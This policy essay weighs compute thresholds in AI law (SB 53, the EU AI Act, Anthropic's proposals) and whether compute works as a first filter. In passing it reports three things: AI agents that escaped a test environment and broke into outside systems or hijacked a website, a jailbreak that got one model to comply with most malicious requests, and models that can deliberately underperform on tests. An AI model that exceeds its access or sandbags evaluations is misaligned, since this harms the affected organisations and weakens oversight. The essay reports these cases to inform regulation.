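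The table sets out the possibilities, assuming that the state was right about the deception category.

| | Definition as it stands | Definition widened to include loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| **Models above 10^26** | Not reportable | Reportable |
| **Models below 10^26** | Not reportable | Not reportable |

As worded, the statute's definition excluded the incident whatever the size of the models, so a line at 10^25 would not have covered it either. McCandlish may be right that the compute line also excluded it, but checking that would require OpenAI's figures.

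The state's response also points mainly to the definition. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the review that followed in November, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, in three recommendations: expand incident reporting and give the state power to order an emergency shutdown; set baseline standards with independent testing; and create a power to limit AI that designs its own successors. None of the three mentions a compute line, although standards that "all AI companies must follow" would presumably reach some developers below the existing one.

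State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the break-in. Both bills set the line at 10^26 operations, though SB 1047 also had a cost test of $100 million, so if Wiener is right, the gap in SB 53 must lie somewhere other than the line. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. He wrote in his veto message, which KQED quotes, that the bill's focus on the largest models "could give the public a false sense of security", but he signed SB 53 with the same line a year later.

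If California widens the definition, the compute line will matter more. The Assembly's background paper describes three other incidents, in which Claude models reached the open internet through a badly configured test environment and gained access to three organisations' systems. Even under a wider definition, such incidents might not be reportable if the models were trained with less than 10^26 operations. The governor's order was meant to cover recently reported incidents, and covering Anthropic's may require changing both the definition and the compute line.

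The gap left the state dependent on what companies chose to disclose. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it before OpenAI did. OpenAI had noticed irregularities in May, but it gave the outside investigators access to only 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. Another incident in May, in which OpenAI agents hijacked a German website, became public only in September, when Reuters reported it. A report under SB 53 would have informed the state but not necessarily the public, because the law exempts incident reports from public-records requests.

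### Open models below the European line

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot take the model back, and users can remove the safeguards. Failing to cover such a model therefore has more lasting consequences than failing to cover one that runs only on its developer's computers. Wiener told Mission Local that countless models are already free to download, many from overseas, and that nobody fully understands the risks they pose.

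Several of the best open models of 2025 were well below even the European line. Their developers published each model's number of parameters and training tokens, so anyone can estimate its pre-training compute. The table also includes Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, whose "tokens" are single letters of the genetic code.

| Model | Released | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute |
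|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Evo 2 | February 2025 | 40 billion | 9.3 trillion | 2.2 × 10^24 |
| Qwen3-235B | April 2025 | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 |

DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on V3. Even if reinforcement learning had doubled the total training compute, R1 would have stayed below 10^25 operations. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested an updated version of R1 with a common jailbreaking technique, a way of wording requests to get past a model's refusals. The model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models in the test.

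That is strong evidence of weak safeguards, but not of a dangerous ability. A model can agree to help with an attack and still be bad at it, and the same evaluation found DeepSeek's models behind the American ones in cybersecurity and software engineering. Judged against other models, leaving DeepSeek's out was defensible at the time. It's hard to say whether it was defensible by an absolute standard, because the comparison doesn't show whether the models could do serious harm. These models are also old by the standards of December 2026, and later open models may have used much more compute.

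The European Commission could designate a capable open model below its line, but California could not. SB 53 would apply to a model like R1 only if it were trained with about 25 times as much compute.

### Biology models

Specialised biology models learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. They can help researchers design medicines, and some could also help someone design a more harmful virus or toxin. In 2025, scientists at the Arc Institute and Stanford used models from the Evo family to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and some of the viruses worked in the laboratory. These viruses don't infect people, but the experiment showed that a model far below every systemic-risk or frontier line can contribute to designing a working virus.

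In a 2025 index, RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience placed 13 of 57 leading biological AI tools in the highest category of misuse risk. Most of the 13 were fully open. The ratings are expert judgements of what the tools could contribute to misuse, and using one to cause harm would still take laboratory skill.

These models were always far below the line because a narrow scientific task needs far less training than a general assistant does, not because algorithms improved. A biology model's training data also matters more than its training compute. Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals and plants to make the model less useful for designing such viruses. A version trained on those genomes with the same compute could be more dangerous.

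Lowering the compute threshold would not be enough to cover models that handle only DNA, such as Evo 2. SB 53 applies only to foundation models, and a DNA-only model probably isn't broad enough to be one. Evo 2 exceeds the EU's 10^23 indicator for general-purpose models, but it doesn't meet the rest of the test because it doesn't generate language, images or video.

President Biden's 2023 order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of the general one. Evo 2 used about 22 times that much compute. But the threshold ended when the order was revoked, a month before Evo 2 came out. California, New York and Illinois kept the general threshold of 10^26 in their own laws, but not the biological one.

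## Who is caught above the line, and what does it cost them?

In April 2025, about 30 publicly available models were above the European line of 10^25 operations and two were above the American line of 10^26. A forecast made that month predicts about 165 and 81 by the end of 2028, with more of the growth coming from larger budgets than from cheaper chips. Few small firms have crossed either line so far. California exempts small firms from most of its duties, but the EU's rules apply regardless of revenue.

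### Forecasting the number of models

Kumar and Manning forecast computing power rather than investment in dollars. They start with all the compute used for AI worldwide and assume that it grows about 4.1-fold a year, a weighted average of two rates. Training compute for the notable models in Epoch AI's database grew 6.3-fold a year from 2017 to 2023, while Romeo Dean forecasts that AI compute will grow 3.4-fold a year. Kumar and Manning give Dean's rate three times as much weight, a choice they admit is subjective.

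They then assume that developers use 40% of this compute to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to experiments and to running finished models. To divide the training compute among large and small models, they use a pattern from the 2017–2023 data:

share of compute in models of size m or smaller = (m / largest run)^k

Here k is between 0.9 and 1.1. If k is 1, models trained with at least a tenth of the largest run's compute account for 90% of the compute, and models in the next tenfold band down account for 9%. Models in the lower band use about a tenth as much compute each, so each band contains roughly the same number of models.

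The number of models in each band depends on how concentrated the industry is. If the largest run uses half of a year's training compute, about five models fit into each band, but if it uses 5%, about 56 do. Kumar and Manning let the share vary between those two values and favour lower shares, because they expect more companies to train at the largest scale. The table shows the median number of models released by the end of each year across 1,000 simulations, with 90% intervals.

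| Line | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10^27 | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |

When applied to 2020–2023, the method produced 90% intervals that contained all the real counts. This test is weaker than it sounds because the method had been fitted to data from the same years.

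The results also depend heavily on the assumptions. The 2028 median for the American line drops to 64 if compute grows 3.7-fold a year and rises to 101 if it grows 4.9-fold. If smaller models get a much larger share of compute than the database suggests, the median for the European line more than doubles, to 359. That could happen, because the database lists only notable models and leaves out many obscure ones. But the EU would not regulate all 165 models in the main forecast. Some will be available only outside the EU, such as in China, and some may be image or video generators that do not count as general-purpose.

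### The count so far

The April 2025 count comes from Epoch AI, which found 30 models above 10^25, including six released in the previous two months. At that pace there would have been about 55 by the end of the year, above the forecast's median but within its interval.

Late 2026 is harder to check because companies disclose so little. If outsiders have overestimated other companies' training compute as they did Anthropic's, a tally based on their estimates will count too many models above the American line. The forecast's medians imply 17 new models above that line in 2026. Since most of Anthropic's models fell below it, I expect the true total in the lower half of the forecast's range of 12 to 38.

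There are also far fewer developers than models. If Nesov's guesses about the Claude models are right, Anthropic alone has released at least six models above 10^25. If the average covered developer had five, the 165 models forecast for 2028 would belong to 33 developers. This affects the cost of compliance, because a company writes one safety framework but has to test and document each new model.

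Few of these developers seem to have small revenues or staffs. Kumar and Manning name xAI, Inflection and Mistral as newcomers that have joined OpenAI and Google DeepMind in training frontier models. But at mid-October prices, renting the chips for a single run cost about $15–25 million at the European line and $150–250 million at the American one. A start-up with rich investors can spend that much before it has much revenue, but a small laboratory without such backing cannot. Some well-known models from challengers, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, stayed below both lines.

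### Cheaper chips or bigger budgets?

According to Kumar and Manning, Dean's forecast of 3.4-fold growth combines three annual increases: the average chip becomes 1.65 times as powerful, the number of chips grows 1.35-fold, and the share of them used for AI grows 1.5-fold. On a logarithmic scale, better chips account for about two fifths of the growth. But newer chips tend to cost more, so some of that gain comes from higher spending. Growth in performance per dollar, which Epoch AI estimates at 49% a year, would account for only about a third.

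A rough calculation shows what this means for the number of models above a line. In the median forecast, each tenfold band just below the largest run gains about 15 new models a year. Hence:

new models above the line each year ≈ 15 × log10(largest run / line)

The forecast's medians imply 48 new models above 10^25 operations in 2028 and 34 above 10^26. These counts are consistent with a largest training run of about 1.6 × 10^28 operations, up from 3.8 × 10^25 in the 2024 data. The table separates the effect of cheaper chips, at Epoch AI's rate, from the effect of bigger budgets.

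| What changes after 2024 | Largest run in 2028 | New models above 10^25 in 2028 | New models above 10^26 in 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper chips and bigger budgets | 1.6 × 10^28 | 48 | 34 |
| Bigger budgets only | 3.2 × 10^27 | 38 | 23 |
| Cheaper chips only | 1.9 × 10^26 | 19 | 4 |

If budgets had stayed at their 2024 level, the American line would catch only about four new models in 2028. Rising spending by AI companies, far more than cheaper compute, is therefore why fixed lines will catch many more models. However, the calculation treats all developers alike, and a university whose budget never grows could cross the line only if compute became cheaper.

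### What a newly covered developer has to do

In the EU, a company with 50 employees has the same basic duties as one with 50,000 once its model's training compute passes 10^25 operations. These duties include evaluating the model and keeping it secure, and they still apply while the company is applying for an exemption.

California requires much less of a company with revenue of $500 million or less. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written shortly before the bill became law, lists what such a company's transparency report must contain: its website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, its languages, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses and any restrictions on use. Most developers publish much of this anyway, and the law lets them include it in a model's ordinary documentation. The company must also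 report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It may not mislead the public about catastrophic risks.

A company above $500 million must write and follow a safety framework that covers ten subjects, including how it tests for catastrophic risk, protects unreleased models from theft and manages risks from using its own models internally. It must review the framework every year and publish a justification within 30 days of any important change. It must also summarize its risk assessments for each new frontier model, send the state a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months, and give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns.

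*California's AI law works by staying narrow*, a broadly favourable commentary from the free-market think tank Reason Foundation, objects that the quarterly summaries are due even when nothing has changed. It warns that they could become a "bureaucratic sludge" that hides real risks. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for a violation, according to the law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

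Neither Orrick nor Reason Foundation estimates what compliance costs, but an example shows how a fixed cost would affect companies of different sizes. If a newly covered developer spent $2 million a year on a few specialists, outside testing and legal advice, that would equal 8–13% of the price of renting chips for one training run at the European line, but only about 1% at the American line. It would be negligible for a company that spends billions on compute.

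The cost also depends on what a company already does. Anthropic said when it endorsed SB 53 that the requirements would formalise practices it already followed, and that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had adopted similar ones. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of frontier AI laws up to June 2026, found that the modest bills that became law mirror industry practice, while stricter ones failed. The law therefore adds little to the costs of established companies, which already have safety teams and published frameworks, while a newcomer has to build both from scratch.

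### What the revenue floor does

California's legislators amended the bill to reduce the burden on smaller companies. They raised the revenue floor from $100 million to $500 million to meet opponents' concerns, so a company with $300 million in revenue that trains a model above 10^26 operations doesn't need a safety framework or quarterly summaries. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and excluded foundation models below the compute line.

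The revenue floor probably helps few companies today, because few small ones can afford a run of 10^26 operations. The floor will matter more if compute keeps getting cheaper. At Epoch AI's rate, and if rents fall in line with chip prices, renting the chips for such a run would cost $20–34 million in five years. Many more developers could then cross the line, but most of California's duties would still apply only to those with high revenue.

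Revenue is an imperfect measure of whether a company can meet the heavier duties. SB 53 counts all the revenue of a company and its affiliates, including revenue unrelated to AI. A carmaker with a small AI team could therefore face those duties, while a laboratory with $2 billion from investors and nothing to sell would have only the lighter ones.

### Anthropic's proposal and Sacks's objection

In its Advanced AI Framework, published in June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a different combination of compute and company-size tests for a US federal law. The law would cover a developer only if it trains models with more than 10^25 operations and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

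Covered developers would have to do more than under SB 53. They would publish a risk report at least every six months, hire an independent evaluator, certify each year that they had followed their safety framework, and regularly test their own security. At least once a year, a government agency would review which developers to cover.

On 30 November, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his argument that it could cover developers of less capable systems, including small firms and independent developers. He said rich laboratories could absorb the cost more easily and would gain an advantage. The article does not estimate the cost or mention a size condition.

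The June proposal largely answers this objection. The table compares how the proposal and the laws now in force would apply to five invented developers, assuming each offers a general-purpose model in both the EU and California.

| Developer and its largest model | EU | California | Anthropic's June proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| University: 2 × 10^25 operations, no revenue, $40 million AI budget | Full duties | None | None |
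| Start-up: 1.5 × 10^26, $80 million revenue, $400 million AI budget | Full duties | Lighter duties | None |
| Laboratory with nothing to sell: 3 × 10^26, no revenue, $2 billion AI budget | Full duties | Lighter duties | Full duties |
| Carmaker: 1.2 × 10^26, $50 billion revenue but none from AI, $200 million AI budget | Full duties | Heavier duties | None |
| Efficient AI company: 6 × 10^25, $5 billion revenue from AI | Full duties | None | Full duties |

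The university and the start-up are the kinds of developer Sacks wants to protect, and neither would have any duties under Anthropic's proposal. The start-up would be better off than it is in California, even though its model is far above the proposed line. Sacks's complaint applies better to the EU's rules, which have a line at 10^25 and no revenue floor.

But Sacks also criticised a later text, a draft federal bill that leaked in October. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces part of his post, which said that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies" but that "it will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". The draft does not name Anthropic, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes the company's head of federal affairs,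 Anthony Cimino, describing the bill as a translation of the framework's ideas into legislative language.

The size condition works differently in the draft bill. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) reports that anyone who trains, or starts to train, a model above 10^25 operations is a "frontier developer", and that a separate test uses revenue of $500 million. This structure resembles SB 53's, but the compute line is ten times lower. A start-up outside the June proposal could therefore come under the draft bill. More start-ups would do so as compute gets cheaper, so Sacks's "eventually" is fair on that point.

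The burden on a start-up depends on which duties the draft gives to developers below the revenue line. If they are like California's, a start-up would have to publish a short report on each model and report serious incidents, which would not put it out of business. According to Rijo's summary, the main duties, such as safety plans and outside evaluations, apply to "the biggest AI labs". Lawmakers could also exempt start-ups below the revenue line by returning to the wording of the June proposal, under which a developer has duties only if it meets both tests.

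The draft may change. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic promised to revise the bill after safety advocates complained that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. They objected that the bill was too weak, not that it covered too many companies.

### Is the frontier at 10^27?

EconoTimes also reports that Sacks said the proposed line is about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 operations associated with leading models. That may be true of the largest runs. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is for two models above 10^27 by the end of 2026, with a range from none to five.

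Four days later, Anthropic disclosed that some of its models that advanced the frontier took less than 10^26 operations to train, which suggests a much lower figure for its models. Nesov guesses that even Fable 5.0, one of its largest, took only 3 × 10^26. At least some leading models are therefore within a factor of ten of the proposed line, not a factor of 100.

Sacks and Anthropic also use different standards. Sacks uses a relative standard, comparing the line with the most advanced models. Anthropic says it based its criteria on how much training a potentially dangerous model needs, which is an absolute standard. Even if the largest runs had reached 10^27 operations, that would not prove a model trained with 5 × 10^25 is harmless. If lawmakers moved the line to Sacks's figure for the frontier, they would exempt some models that were at the frontier when they came out.

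## Can a single compute number still serve as a first filter?

Training compute can still work as a first filter if lawmakers set the line low and ask little of the developers who cross it. Developers can estimate compute before training, and they can't easily fake it without making a weaker model. But compute predicts ability only loosely. Recent data suggest that a model could easily turn out either dangerous or harmless across a roughly hundredfold range of compute, and moving the line doesn't narrow that range.

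### What a first filter has to do

A first filter takes little effort to apply and narrows many models down to a few that someone can examine properly. It should miss few dangerous models and flag no more than examiners can handle. Regulators need the result early, preferably before training starts, and outsiders should be able to check it.

The filter can select some harmless models, because an examination follows. Examining them wastes time and money, but it corrects the mistake. If the filter misses a dangerous model, no later step will catch it.

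Regulators in other fields already use a single number to decide what to examine more closely, without treating it as proof of harm. Heim and Koessler give the example of the US Environmental Protection Agency, which studies a contaminant's ecological risk in depth only if its concentration exceeds a set level. The EU's Digital Services Act requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

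### The case for compute

Heim and Koessler argue that compute works better as a first filter than any other single measure. The table summarises how they compare it with tests of a model's abilities and with effective compute, which adjusts for better algorithms.

| Measure | How closely it follows danger | Known before training? | Easy to game? | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Loosely | Yes, as an estimate | No: using less compute usually gives a weaker model | Yes, through the company that supplies the chips |
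| Capability tests | More closely | No, and forecasts are unreliable | Yes: a developer can pick favourable tests, or a model can underperform on purpose | With difficulty; they may have to repeat the tests |
| Effective compute | As closely as the score used to calculate it | No | Depends on the score | With difficulty, and publishing it may reveal trade secrets |

Effective compute is meant to account for better algorithms, but Heim and Koessler advise regulators not to use it yet. Researchers haven't agreed on which score to base it on, or on whether to measure that score before or after post-training. A direct estimate of risk would in principle be better still, but there is little historical data to base one on, and experts would have to think through a huge number of scenarios. The number of parameters is easy to count but misleading, because some designs add many parameters without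 adding much ability, and developers can remove parameters from a finished model with little loss.

Compute also gives some indication of what a developer can afford. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a reply to critics including Governor Newsom, calls compute thresholds "the best tool we have to reduce the burden of AI regulation". Compute keeps this advantage for now because rental prices for computing power have risen. Heim and Koessler estimated that a training run at the European threshold cost $7 million in 2024, using what they called an optimistic rental price, and by October 2026 the cost was at least twice that.

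*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, takes much the same view. It describes a threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny" and recommends that every law using one include a way to update it. One reason it gives for using thresholds is that abilities can appear abruptly, as arithmetic did at around 2 × 10^22 operations during the development of GPT-3. If nobody can predict what the next large model will be able to do, it makes sense to look closely at the largest ones.

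The case for using a single compute number as a first filter depends on what happens to a model after it crosses the line. Heim and Koessler think a crude measure should trigger only light, provisional duties, such as notifying the regulator and testing the model, while better measures decide which safeguards it needs. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) supports compute thresholds less strongly, concluding that, "if used at all", they may work best as a simple initial screen and should not stand alone.

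Compute is also harder to check from outside than it appears from the table. Outsiders have overestimated Anthropic's training compute, for example. To check it, a regulator needs records from the developer or its supplier.

### Hooker's and Cohere's objections

Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that compute thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Cohere, the AI company whose research lab Hooker then headed, made a similar case to policymakers in *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024). That primer draws heavily on Hooker's essay, so the two should not count as independent assessments.

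Critics' most concrete evidence is that small models often beat large ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. Aya 23 8B also easily outperforms BLOOM, with only 4.5% as many parameters. On a public leaderboard of open models, Hooker found a growing number of large models that scored below the best model with fewer than 13 billion parameters.

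These are comparisons of size, though, and the laws count operations. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon 180B saw 3.5 trillion. By the standard formula:

Llama-3 8B: 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP

Falcon 180B: 6 × (1.8 × 10^11) × (3.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP

Falcon has more than 22 times as many parameters as the smaller model that outperforms it, but used only about five times as much compute. Compute is still a wrong predictor of which model is better, but it is off by much less than parameter count. A compute threshold set anywhere between the two would have caught Falcon and missed the better model.

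Hooker also argues that researchers are bad at predicting which abilities appear at which scale, so nobody can tell whether a threshold is in the right place. The Institute for Law & AI sees the same unpredictability as a reason to have a threshold. Not knowing what large models will do is a good reason to examine them, but it doesn't justify choosing 10^26 over 10^25 or show that models below the threshold are safe.

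A third objection, raised by Cohere, is that a model's risk depends not only on its abilities but also on its training data, its safeguards and where people use it. The company contrasts compute with thresholds for low birth weight and for obstacles near airports, where the link between the number and the harm is direct and well established. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a poor measure of risk. They reply that many harms, such as discrimination in hiring, call for rules on how people use AI, and that privacy and copyright rules should apply to general-purpose models of every size. In their view, most AI regulation should not depend on compute. That answers the complaint that thresholds ignore present-day harms, as long as lawmakers pass the other rules.

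Hooker warns that a vaguely defined compute count is easy to manipulate. This objection has lost some force in Europe, where the European Commission has since issued detailed guidance on what to include, but it applies more to the American state laws, which leave several questions open. Heim and Koessler distinguish evasion from progress. With a given method, a developer can't cut compute without making the model less capable, and finding a better method is ordinary research. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* objects that a threshold gives companies one more reason to do that research. Start-ups, universities and Chinese laboratories already have to use compute sparingly. The motive matters little to a regulator, because a capable model ends up below the threshold either way.

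*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds "a clear lack of consensus" in the research on compute thresholds. Some researchers favour them, some oppose them, and others would accept them only in combination with more direct measures of risk. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) asked experts about 98 statements. They generally agreed that different purposes should have different types of threshold, but were divided on what role training compute should play.

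### How well compute predicts ability

In the 809 models studied by Mertens and colleagues, training compute accounts for 32% of the variation in scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Among models from ten major developers, it accounts for 45%. Adding release period and developer raises these shares to 53% and 64%. A regulator who also knows who developed a model and when it was released can therefore predict its score a good deal better. But between a third and a half of the variation comes from differences between individual models that these three factors don't explain.

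With developer and period held constant, ten times as much compute would raise a typical model's score from 50% to about 69%, after correcting for lucky guesses. Among the major developers' smaller models, the same increase would raise a score from 50% to 75%, but among their larger ones only to 61%. Each group has just 61 models, so the exact figures are shaky, but compute seems to separate models least among the large ones, where a filter operates.

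Other tests show a similar pattern. On GPQA Diamond, the set of difficult science questions, Epoch AI found that most models trained with less than 10^24 operations did little better than chance. Above that, each tenfold increase in compute added about 12 percentage points. But the trend leaves out many of the best models, including OpenAI's o1, because Epoch AI had no compute estimates for them (Denain, 2025, *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*).

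Models trained to reason with reinforcement learning are the most likely to break the trend between training compute and ability. *10x more training compute 5x greater task length kind of*, a post on LessWrong, relates compute to the length of the tasks a model can complete. A commenter there pointed out that DeepSeek's R1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both trained this way, lie above the line from GPT-2 to GPT-4. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pre-training made up 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act, so one total described most models fairly well. The same total can now represent very different mixtures of training. Epoch AI still thinks that the most advanced abilities will probably appear in the models with the most compute, and that a regulator can use compute to decide which models to examine without predicting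 exactly what they can do.

Compute is more useful for judging how good a model could become. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected results for several thousand open models, most of which other people had fine-tuned from a smaller number of base models. For each level of pre-training compute, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed. At 10^24 operations, that score was 56% on MMLU-Pro and 54% on hard mathematics problems.

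The ceiling followed compute much more closely than the scores of untuned models did. When Zhang and colleagues compared base models with slightly larger ones, the larger model did worse in 27–36% of cases, depending on the test, while the ceiling fell in only about 5% of cases. They also fitted the curve to one generation of models and checked it against the next. It held up well on most tests, but newer models kept exceeding it in mathematics.

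A first filter is meant to catch models that could be dangerous, so the ceiling is more relevant than the average. The stable results are surprising because other researchers have estimated that the compute needed for a given ability falls several-fold a year. Perhaps the top 2% already used the best methods available, and later improvements mostly helped the rest catch up. But nearly all the models used less than 10^25 operations, and none of the tests measured a dangerous ability. If hacking resembles mathematics more than general knowledge, its ceiling will keep rising and the compute threshold will need to fall.

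### A sorting example

An example with invented numbers shows how a loose relationship affects a compute threshold. Suppose a model is dangerous when its effective compute exceeds 10^26 operations. Suppose also that better methods have made developers ten times as efficient on average since the base year. The gains follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude, so about two thirds of developers became between 3 and 32 times as efficient.

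A developer with the average gain reaches the danger level at 10^25 operations. For any other amount of training compute:

chance of danger = Φ((log10(training compute) − 25) / 0.5)

Here Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations from the middle. A model trained with 10^25 operations has a 50% chance of being dangerous. The chance is 10% at about 10^24.4 (2.3 × 10^24) and 90% at about 10^25.6 (4.4 × 10^25). Compute alone is a poor guide to whether a model is dangerous between those two points, which differ by a factor of 19.

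Suppose that developers train 15 models a year in each tenfold band of compute, about the rate Kumar and Manning's forecast implies, and that the largest run is 10^27. Half of the 60 models above 10^23 would then be dangerous.

| Line | Models examined | Harmless models examined | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 45 | 15 | 0.1 |
| 2.3 × 10^24 | 40 | 10 | 0.4 |
| 10^25 | 30 | 3 | 3 |
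| 4.4 × 10^25 | 20 | 0.4 | 10 |
| 10^26 | 15 | 0.1 | 15 |

A line left at 10^26, where it belonged in the base year, misses 15 dangerous models, half of the total. Moving it to 10^25 corrects for the average gain and cuts the misses to three. The remaining errors come from differences between developers. Lowering the line further would catch more dangerous models only by examining more harmless ones. If the average gain reached a hundredfold the next year, the regulator could move the line to 10^24 and would again miss three dangerous models and examine three harmless ones.

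New training methods therefore cause two problems for a regulator. They raise the average gain, which the regulator can fix by updating the compute threshold, and they also widen the spread if only some developers have them. Epoch AI argues that periodic updates would be enough if only pre-training algorithms had changed, but probably won't be now that developers combine so many different methods.

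The real uncertain band is wider than the example's. In the data of Mertens and colleagues, the ten major developers' efficiencies have a standard deviation of about 0.46 orders of magnitude, close to the example's 0.5. But models from the same developer also differ, with a 41-fold gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.63. Combined, the two give about 0.78. With the example's other numbers unchanged, the band would span a factor of 100, from 10^24 to 10^26, with the European threshold in the middle and the American one at the top.

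Knowing the developer's usual efficiency would narrow the band from 100-fold to 41-fold. The true band may be narrower still, because the largest models seem to vary less, or wider, because the data leave out reasoning models, which probably add to the spread.

### What a miss costs

Where to put the line within the band depends on how bad it is to miss a dangerous model compared with examining a safe one. If a miss is r times as bad, the regulator should examine any model whose chance of being dangerous is above 1 / (1 + r). The table shows where this rule puts the line for the example's spread of 0.5 and for the wider spread of 0.78.

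| Cost of a miss, in needless examinations | Examine if the chance of danger exceeds | Best line, spread of 0.5 | Best line, spread of 0.78 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ninth | 90% | 4.4 × 10^25 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 50% | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 9 | 10% | 2.3 × 10^24 | 10^24 |
| 99 | 1% | 6.9 × 10^23 | 1.5 × 10^23 |

If a miss is nine times as bad as a needless examination and the spread is 0.5, a line at 10^25 produces errors that are together as bad as 30 needless examinations a year. Lowering the line to 2.3 × 10^24 reduces that to about 13. With the wider spread, a line at 10^26 would be best only if a needless examination were nine times as bad as a miss, which is hard to believe for a law meant to prevent catastrophes.

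When missing a dangerous model is worse than flagging a harmless one, more uncertainty is therefore a reason to set a lower line. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends a margin of safety in AI risk thresholds for a similar reason. Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators could leave a roughly tenfold buffer for future improvements in post-training. In the example, that buffer would put the line at 10^24, which would miss almost no dangerous models but send 15 harmless ones a year to examination.

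Whether 15 is too many depends on what an examination involves. A short notice with some test results would cost a developer little, so the line could be low. A full set of evaluations, security measures and incident reports costs much more, so the line should be higher. The EU attaches the full set to a single line at 10^25, which makes that line more than a first filter, and some complaints about burdens on small developers are really about the duties. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) observes that people differ in how many needless audits they would accept to avoid missing a dangerous system. Two people who agree on all the data above could therefore still want lines a factor of ten apart.

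If the threshold is set too low, it can't separate harmful uses from ordinary ones, however much harm a miss would do. *Small models, big threats* (2026) compared the compute needed for several harmful campaigns using small models with the compute used for ordinary work, such as predicting protein structures, transcribing customer calls and training recommendation engines. It found that compute limits strict enough to block the harmful campaigns would also disrupt many of the ordinary uses.

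## Can the line be repaired by moving it or adding a second test?

By December 2026, neither the EU nor California had changed the compute line in its law. Lowering a line makes up for the average gain in training efficiency, but some developers would still train more efficiently than others. Several proposals therefore replace compute or add a second test. A low compute line combined with tests of company size and model ability would handle most cases, but it would still find a small developer's dangerous model late, if at all.

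In the table, a test copes with cheaper chips if falling prices don't bring small developers under the full rules. It copes with better algorithms if it still catches a dangerous model trained with little compute.

| Test | Copes with cheaper chips? | Copes with better algorithms? | Known before training? | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute, with regular revision | Only if the line rises | Only if the line falls | Yes, if announced early | Yes, with chip records |
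| Effective compute | No | Yes, if someone can measure the gain | Roughly | Hardly |
| Fraction of the largest run | Partly | No | Only if a regulator publishes the largest run | With company records |
| Most capable few models | Yes | Yes, but only for the top few | No | Yes, after release |
| Training cost | Yes | No | Roughly | Yes, with chip records and market prices |
| Company size | Yes | Only for large companies | Yes | Mostly, from accounts |
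| Capability tests | Yes | Yes | No | With access to the model |
| Pretraining loss | Yes | Only for pre-training | As a forecast | With a shared test text |

### Revising the number

The European Commission can change the 10^25 threshold without a new law. Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act requires it to adopt delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, whenever the threshold needs to change to reflect the state of the art. The law firm Pinsent Masons calls this a statutory duty. Under Article 97, Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend that by another three.

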